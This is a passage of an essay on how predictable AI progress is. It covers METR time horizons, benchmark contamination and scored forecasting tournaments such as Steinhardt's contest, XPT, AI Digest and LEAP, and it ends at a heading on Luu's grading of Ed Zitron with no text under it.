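Later work suggests that people can often predict a stronger model's performance from weaker models' results. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) reduced the benchmark scores of about 100 public models to a few general measures of capability. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves against these measures, and the weaker models' scores were enough to predict the stronger ones'. OpenAI similarly reported predicting GPT-4's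 success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. These methods need some signal to extrapolate. When the final answers are all wrong but partial credit is rising from model to model, the failure is weak evidence about the next model. It deserves more weight if partial credit has stayed flat over several models.

### Published failures become training targets

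A critic who publishes a failure also tells developers what to fix. They can collect similar problems, pay people to write more, or reward success on them during reinforcement learning. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in one important range of task lengths, most of METR's tasks were security exercises and machine-learning engineering, which OpenAI had openly trained its coding models to do. The range contained only 14 tasks, so one or two more successes would noticeably raise a model's result. The essay argues that METR measures what developers were already working on, so progress elsewhere may be slower, though it doesn't accuse them of aiming at METR's chart.

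A model can learn to answer particular test items without gaining the skill they test, and new items can help to tell the two apart. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested models on new problems written in the style of a popular benchmark. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly learned the old ones, but the leading models did about equally well on both. New items in the same style can't show how far the skill extends, though, as o3's poor score on the second version of ARC-AGI showed.

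WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, gives some idea of how models improve on tasks developers aren't targeting. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools. Epoch AI notes that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of set-up, and finds that when reasoning models arrived, progress sped up on three measures dominated by mathematics and programming but not on WeirdML. Even so, *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that the length of task models could complete doubled about every five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These lengths are rough because language models estimated how long the tasks would take people. Targeted training may explain part of the recent acceleration elsewhere, but it can't explain most of the progress on WeirdML.

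If someone predicts that models will fail a particular test, the prediction is wrong once models pass it, however developers fixed the failure. But a claim that models lack the underlying skill isn't refuted until they succeed on items they couldn't have trained for.

### Difficulty for people and for machines

People tend to rank tasks by how much effort they take a person. The roboticist Hans Moravec warned against this in *Mind Children* (1988), observing that computers could reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, while the perception and movement of a one-year-old were extremely hard for them. He argued that we see and move without noticing how hard it is because those abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and we aren't very good at it. The ranking is different again for language models, and depends partly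 on how much relevant text exists and whether software can check the answers.

The effort a task takes people is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can do it. Language models were already writing competent programs when they still failed at coloured-grid puzzles that most people found fairly easy, so failure at an easy task didn't mean they would fail at every harder one. Success at a very hard task doesn't guarantee success at ordinary work either. In 2026, the year AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) similarly reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and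 its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even within software, the time a task takes people is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the AI systems. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. So going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A critic who saw a model manage 3-minute tasks and fail at 20-minute ones would have had particularly little reason to think success at the longer tasks was far away.

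### METR's time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures a task's difficulty rather than how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

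The table gives METR's estimates for several models. The GPT-2 estimate comes from the newsletter Understanding AI, the Claude Opus 4.6 estimate from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the GPT-6 Astra estimate from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. METR tested GPT-6 Astra on a newer set of tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
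|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | – |

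In January 2026, METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, which multiplies it by about 3.6 a year. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 (about 7 times a year) and 89 days for models since 2024 (about 17 times a year). Faisal gives the latest doubling time, from November 2026, as 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

The individual horizons are less certain than the trend. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time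 horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions, software scores them, and the people timed for comparison knew nothing about the project beforehand. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data on how AI performs in research at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal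 one and 41 times as long as Google's. A prediction that models will still fail at messy, long-running work next year is therefore safer than it would seem from METR's chart alone.

### The speed-up after 2024

Forecasters who extrapolated carefully could still be wrong because the trend changed. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

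Epoch AI checked whether this was an accident of curve fitting by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on four measures and comparing how well each predicted later results. On three measures, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several things had changed within a few months, including increases in reinforcement learning and in compute for each answer, so the analysis can't show which was responsible.

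The easy stretch that Fithian found could explain part of METR's speed-up, since models crossed most of it between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. But the horizon then grew from one hour to twelve in a year, well beyond that stretch, so the stretch can't explain all of the speed-up.

In February 2025, the horizon was about an hour. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, it would have reached 40 hours around the start of 2028. GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours in 2026, so a forecast that missed the change would have been off by roughly one to two years.

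Progress may be speeding up again. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The best public scores don't clearly show a second speed-up. On Epoch AI's index, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Astra's score as 166, a rise that roughly matches the pace of the previous two years.

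Progress could also slow down. Carlini compares language models with the US space programme, whose share of the federal budget grew about fortyfold in seven years. An observer in the 1960s could reasonably have expected a moon base, but funding soon fell by half and never recovered. Progress in language models also depends on rapidly growing budgets. If they stopped growing, today's failures would probably last longer.

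### When is a present failure informative?

For a casual user who has tried one prompt, poor elicitation is the most likely reason that a failure won't last, and it is easy to check. It matters less when competent testers report the failure. METR's two scaffolds changed GPT-4o's horizon by about half and made little difference to the Claude models, whereas a year of new models multiplied the best horizon by about twelve. Compounding and the S-shaped curve explain why people who look only at finished tasks or raw scores notice progress so late, but they don't cause that progress.

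A rough calculation shows how much the quality of a test matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a task will stay beyond language models for many years. If a single casual prompt would fail 90% of the time even without a lasting limit, its failure raises the probability of such a limit only to 22%. If skilled testers instead try three successive generations of models, each of which would have a 40% chance of success without a lasting limit, three failures raise the probability from 20% to 54%. The increase would be smaller if all three generations had the same gap in their training data, because their failures wouldn't be independent.

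A failure is stronger evidence about next year if the model fails the same tasks on every attempt, if partial-credit scores aren't rising, and if developers have already tried to fix the problem. Knowing the cause also helps. If a fact is missing from the training data, for example, a larger model trained on the same data won't know it either.

The poor results on Epoch AI's office tasks and METR's judgement tasks are better evidence than a failed prompt, because experienced testers obtained them with some of the strongest models. A plausible cause is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as Newsroom America explains. But the judgement tasks are new to METR's suite, so there is no record yet of several generations of models failing at them.

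## How accurate are forecasts that were written down and scored?

Forecasters who wrote down numbers have mostly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, sometimes by several years. Their most accurate forecasts came from a survey that covered only 2025. Outside benchmarks, they have sometimes expected too much and sometimes too little. Scored forecasts are better evidence than the famous failed predictions because tournament records also include unremarkable forecasts that turned out right.

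### How to score a probability

In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Experts gave it 8.6%. Under the Brier rule, which squares the gap between probability and outcome, the superforecasters' penalty was (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' was (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have received 0.25. If AI had not reached the standard by then, the superforecasters' penalty would have been about 0.0005 and the experts' about 0.007.

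The rule rewards honesty. If the true chance is p and a forecaster states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The expected Brier score has two parts. The first, p(1 − p), depends only on the true probability p, so no forecaster can avoid it. The second, (q − p)², is a penalty that is zero only when the forecast q equals p. If the true chance of olympiad gold was 30%, this penalty is about 0.08 for a forecast of 2.3% and 0.05 for a forecast of 8.6%.

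Some tournaments instead use a logarithmic rule, which penalizes false certainty much more heavily. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the Brier penalty is 0.98, and if the forecast was 0.01%, the penalty is barely higher, at 1.00. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. A critic who says a model will never do something, and means it literally, is forecasting a probability of zero, and the logarithmic penalty is infinite if the model does it.

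One event can't show that a forecast was bad, since things with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. With many questions, we can check calibration, which is how closely the forecast probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about a fifth of the events given a 20% chance should happen. Crowd forecasts are usually well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

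For a quantity such as a benchmark score, forecasters usually give a median and a range. The result should land above the median half the time and outside a 90% range one time in ten.

### Steinhardt's contest, 2021

The first clear miss came from a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group set up in August 2021. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be at the end of June in each of the next four years.

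| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the crowd's 90% range. If the four questions were independent and the crowd was well calibrated, two or more such misses would happen about 5% of the time. The size of the miss on MATH is more informative, because the best score arrived almost three years earlier than the crowd expected. Its forecasts were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Google's Minerva result came out on the day the question closed. A day later it wouldn't have counted, but the forecast for 2023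 would have been wrong instead.

Poor motivation might explain some of this, because the prizes averaged only about $80 per person for each benchmark. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and an interest in AI. It gave about a one in four chance that MATH scores would be higher in 2026 than they already were in June 2022. Steinhardt, whose group created MATH, had himself been surprised by how much progress the crowd expected. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

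The best score was 6.9% and hardly anyone had tried the benchmark yet, so the forecasters had very little to extrapolate from and good reason to give a wide range. A jump of this size had happened before on Lambada, an older language test, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022

A larger exercise the following year had the same problem with AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred:

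| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier penalty is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both groups would have done much better by answering 50% every time.

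That comparison is a bit unfair because all four events happened, so a person who gave every event a 90% chance would score very well. The full set of 38 questions is a better test of skill, and there the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts' advantage on AI may have come partly from optimism. Climate experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, where progress was slower than forecast. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, though, so this evidence is only suggestive.

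Neither superforecasters nor experts, as individuals, beat a simple program that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such programs. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the program that continued the trend.

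Participants clearly outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, so the exercise measured some skill. But accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risks, so knowing who forecast the 2024 benchmarks well is little help in deciding whose view of 2100 to trust.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The most accurate set of forecasts came from a group that few people would have picked. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through X and its newsletter, to predict what AI would do in 2025. Most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, reports these medians:

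| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks (expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
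| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right. Forecasts were about seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified and about thirteen too low on OSWorld, but the two errors are nearly the same size in log-odds. The error on Cybench was almost twice as large. Some respondents had reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed rather than from past scores. Others thought companies would withhold good results because a high hacking score would attract scrutiny.

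The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%. Respondents reasonably considered that companies were training for the benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly through the middle of the range. But in Epoch AI's own runs, all the models together had solved only 87% of the problems, so the forecast required one system to solve about that many on its own.

A group with such strong expectations might have guessed high on everything and been accurate only because progress was fast that year. Its forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, which is some evidence for that, but its forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld were too low, which is evidence against it. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast faster progress than the others and were no more accurate.

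Timing matters when comparing these forecasts. The Metaculus forecasting question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) at one point showed a median of 65.7% from 15 forecasters, with the middle half of the crowd's distribution running from 52% to 78.5%. It later showed 42.4% from 22 forecasters. The later forecast looks as accurate as the survey's 40%, but more of the year had passed when it was made.

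A forecast's measured accuracy can depend on who runs the test. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI reported a score of over 32% for o3-mini with a programming tool, while Epoch AI got 11% from the same model with its own scaffold. A forecast of 20% would have been more than 12 points below OpenAI's result and about 9 points above Epoch AI's.

Respondents were less accurate on the survey's other questions. They gave chances of 60%, 65% and 30% that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, for model autonomy, and for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier penalty is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The forecast on weapons was low because respondents doubted that models could invent new threats or give meaningful help to people with only basic training, either of which would have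 been enough for the higher level.

They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on months-old data for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the real starting point at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple. Tripling from that level would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

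### FrontierMath forecasts from the expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. Its first survey included FrontierMath, whose problems typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The problems are unpublished, and their answers are nearly impossible to guess. A quarter are at the level of strong undergraduates or olympiad contestants, half need graduate-level knowledge, and a quarter need a specialist. Tetlock and Karger report these median forecasts for the best score:

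| Group | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Public | 27% | 38% | 50% |

Superforecasters gave answers similar to the experts'. The result at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, a modest miss. The median expert had given a one in four chance to a score above 41.3%, so the result was just within the range the experts considered normal.

The forecasting error became very large in 2026. Todd reports that the best score had reached 94% by September. The median expert had given a 25% chance that it would pass 93% by the end of 2030. Todd, who sits on the panel and had argued publicly that human-level AI might come by 2030, had forecast 97% for 2030 but only 32% for the end of 2026.

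In their written explanations, some panelists based low forecasts on claimed limits of language models. One mathematician doubted that the models could ever excel at complex mathematics, calling them "linguistic pattern-replication machines". Another panelist expected slow progress until models could train on richer human proofs. Panelists with high forecasts tended to look at earlier benchmarks. One noted how quickly scores on MATH had risen from 7% to 90% and thought 70% to 80% or more was plausible on FrontierMath by 2028. That forecast was bold at the time, but progress was faster than the panelist expected.

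However, the test changed between the forecasts and the result. The scores run as follows:

| When | Best reported result on Tiers 1–3 | Version |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 19% (o4-mini) | Original |
| August 2025 | 29% (Gemini 2.5) | Original |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | Original |
| June 2026 | 87% (Claude Fable 5) | Corrected |
| September 2026 | 94% | Almost certainly corrected |

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, changed 123 problems in the first three tiers and dropped five, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models kept similar rankings but all scored higher.

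Some of the jump from 40.7% to 94% is therefore due to better answer keys. But the forecasters still underestimated progress in mathematics. If a third of the original problems had no reachable correct answer, then a score of 40.7% on the whole set was about 61% on the sound problems, at a time when experts expected 31%. The highest possible score on the original test would have been 67%, so the experts' forecast of 75% for 2030 would have been impossible to reach, even though it was far too low for the ability they had in mind. These figures are rough because a model might still get credit on some faulty problems.

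Contamination is a less likely explanation. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch AI holds some back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on the first three tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the held-back problems. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

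OpenAI then reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. FrontierMath can no longer distinguish between the best systems, so Epoch AI has built a successor with no answer key. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove them in Lean within a fixed budget.

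### Programming and time horizons

The panel's programming forecasts proved wrong sooner. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert forecast as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

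A reader commenting under the institute's article points out that this section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, the best score is partly luck. If twenty models each had an independent 10% chance of solving each problem, there would be a 68% chance that at least one of them solved four or more, a score of at least 27%. Forecasters who expected steady progress could easily overlook that the question was about the highest score. Todd gives a higher result, 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15. The sources don't explain the difference, but the forecast for 2026 was too low by either figure.

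In spring 2026, the panel also predicted METR's time horizon, at 80% reliability instead of 50%. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the medians:

| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Year the horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
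| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That result exceeded the public's end-of-year forecast and nearly reached the other two.

The experts' two medians together imply an abrupt slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means the horizon doubles about every seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another one and a quarter doublings, and a date in 2030 allows three to four years for them. From January 2027, the horizon would therefore double only every 29 to 39 months. It looks as if many panelists followed the trend for a few months and then relied on a general feeling that eight hours is a long time. But medians of separate questions needn't describe any single person's view,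 and progress might really slow down.

### Did the panelists change their minds?

Experts and superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's importance, but not by much. In LEAP's first survey and again nine months later, respondents rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, 8 a technology of the century and 9 a technology of the millennium. Among people who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. Superforecasters started lower than experts and moved furthest, as one would hope of people who had underestimated recent progress.

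Forecasters can be very surprised by benchmark results without changing their answers much on a question like this one. A panelist could decide that mathematics had turned out easier for AI than expected and still think that hospitals and building sites will change slowly. If most of the panel comes to agree this century that artificial general intelligence exists, the median expert expects that to happen by about 2050. The panel defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms most skilled professionals at almost all of their non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as human labour. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

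Some of the panel's answers are hard to score. One question asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been "slow", "moderate" or "rapid". A panelist who is certain that progress will be rapid, but expects only 60% of the panel to call it that, should answer 60%, so the answer is not the probability of rapid progress. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a critic writing as titotal explained the problem and the institute revised its report.

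### What separated good forecasts from bad ones?

Forecasts over shorter horizons are not always more accurate. The AI Digest respondents did well at forecasting one year ahead, and LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2025 were much closer than those for later years. But Steinhardt's crowd missed MATH by 38 points when forecasting only ten months ahead. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from a tournament with cash prizes and found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years out did worse than those under a year. The amount of earlier data may matter more. In 2021, forecasters had one or two scores on MATH, while by 2025 they could look up how several older benchmarks had gone from first attempt to saturation.

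Forecasters who knew the field were somewhat more accurate. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament, and higher forecasts than the public on FrontierMath. But within LEAP, Tetlock and Karger found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. AI researchers also seem to make large errors. Those surveyed in December 2024 expected a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems to remain unsolved until about 2054. Todd argues that the leaders of AI companies came closest, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. They have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but they also have products to sell and rarely state probabilities that can be scored.

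Extrapolating a trend was the most reliable method, as it had been in the 2022 tournament. It was hard to choose which trend to extrapolate, because progress had sped up with the first reasoning models, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster pace would last. Todd often put forecasts halfway between the slower and faster trends, and they were too low.

The misses since 2025 aren't independent. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon all measure skills that reasoning models improved at the same time, so three forecasts that were too low are closer to one surprise than to three. If progress slowed sharply, people who had learned to raise every forecast a little would all overestimate at once.

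In the Metaculus tournament, the direction of forecasters' errors depended on the kind of question. Prieto found that they underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, perhaps slightly, economic indicators. These errors cancelled out, so there was no overall bias. One reading is that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while the rest of the world takes longer to respond. Prieto is cautious about this reading because some of the other indicators had little to do with AI. The computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and paper counts over six months depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 had much effect.

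Later results only partly fit that reading. Forecasters overestimated public concern in 2025, and Todd notes that most of them correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. But revenue has repeatedly beaten forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Use at work was also slightly higher than expected, at 5.7% of tasks at the end of 2025, when most panelists had predicted about 4%. Revenue seems to follow capability more quickly than public opinion or employment does. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI develops, and that people who became good at extending capability curves have a much worse record in those areas.

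Driverless taxis will be a useful test because extrapolating the trend gives a lower number than the experts do. Tetlock and Karger estimate that autonomous vehicles made 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert expects 7% in 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster doubles the share every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030.

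## Which predictions of limits have held?

Predictions of limits have held best for robots, driverless vehicles and the wider economy. Some weaknesses of language models, such as making false statements, have also persisted, but claims that the models were about to stop improving have mostly been wrong. The share of all such predictions that has held is hard to estimate, because people remember the most striking failed predictions and few critics keep a complete list.

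### Why overturned claims are easier to remember

If a critic says that language models can't do something yet and gives no date, a model that does it would refute the claim, but no number of failures can confirm it, because a model could still succeed next year.

Now imagine that critics make 100 such claims, and that each year models overturn a tenth of those still standing.

| Years since the claims | Overturned | Still open |
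|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | 27 | 73 |
| 10 | 65 | 35 |
| 20 | 88 | 12 |

The critics' record looks worse every year, although the rate at which their predictions are overturned stays the same. If every critic had said "not within three years", 73 of them would have been right.

Selective memory makes this worse. Suppose that after three years people retell two-thirds of the overturned claims, because they make good stories, but only one in 25 of the others. A newcomer then hears of 21 claims, of which 18, or 86%, turned out wrong. It looks as if such claims are usually overturned, though almost three-quarters of them still stand.

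People collect optimists' failed predictions in the same way. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, has one category for falsified forecasts, one for open forecasts and none for forecasts that came true. Its oldest entry is from 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. Another entry is Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Both forecasts were wrong, but we can't use the site to estimate how often optimists are wrong, because it leaves out their successes.

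Admirers can also be selective about a forecaster's record. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned about the dangers of AI. The essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that newcomers to the effective altruism community tended to know about his contributions but not about the weaker parts of his forecasting record.

A fairer method is to grade a whole list, preferably one that the forecaster fixed in advance.

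### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, who later answered Sutton's essay with *A Better Lesson*, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He dated most of them "no earlier than" a given year, and others "by" a given year or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

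In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall. In mid-2026, he settled seven more in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, some 18 months early, which left 19 open. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and that no robot in regular service would carry packages from a vehicle into a house. He found no demonstration that worked repeatedly for even one of the care tasks. He had also predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

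A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date is wrong only if it happens sooner. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, were wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark both predictions as "not wrong" when those years come.

Brooks also grades himself, which matters most when the result is ambiguous. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo seems to offer one already. Brooks has a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like the promised technology but rely on human help. Waymo's staff can send instructions to its cars, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. Remote help was important during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when the cars sent requests for people to confirm what to do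 at dark traffic lights and the backlog contributed to blocked junctions. Despite the human help, most passengers would probably say that the taxi had no driver.

He applied a stricter test to his prediction that such taxis wouldn't operate in 50 large cities before 2028. He now counts services that use remote helpers, and he still expects to be right. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would then have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50.

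Brooks's list contains little about language models. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts this as a success because of language models, though he admits that he didn't foresee them and was lucky with the date. His scoring is generous, since language models are themselves a form of deep learning. More relevant are his statements from January 2025 that the world was not on the verge of eliminating coding as a job or replacing scientists with AI programs. Both jobs still exist, but "on the verge" has no date, so it is unclear when the statements could count as right.

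### Luu's grading of Ed Zitron

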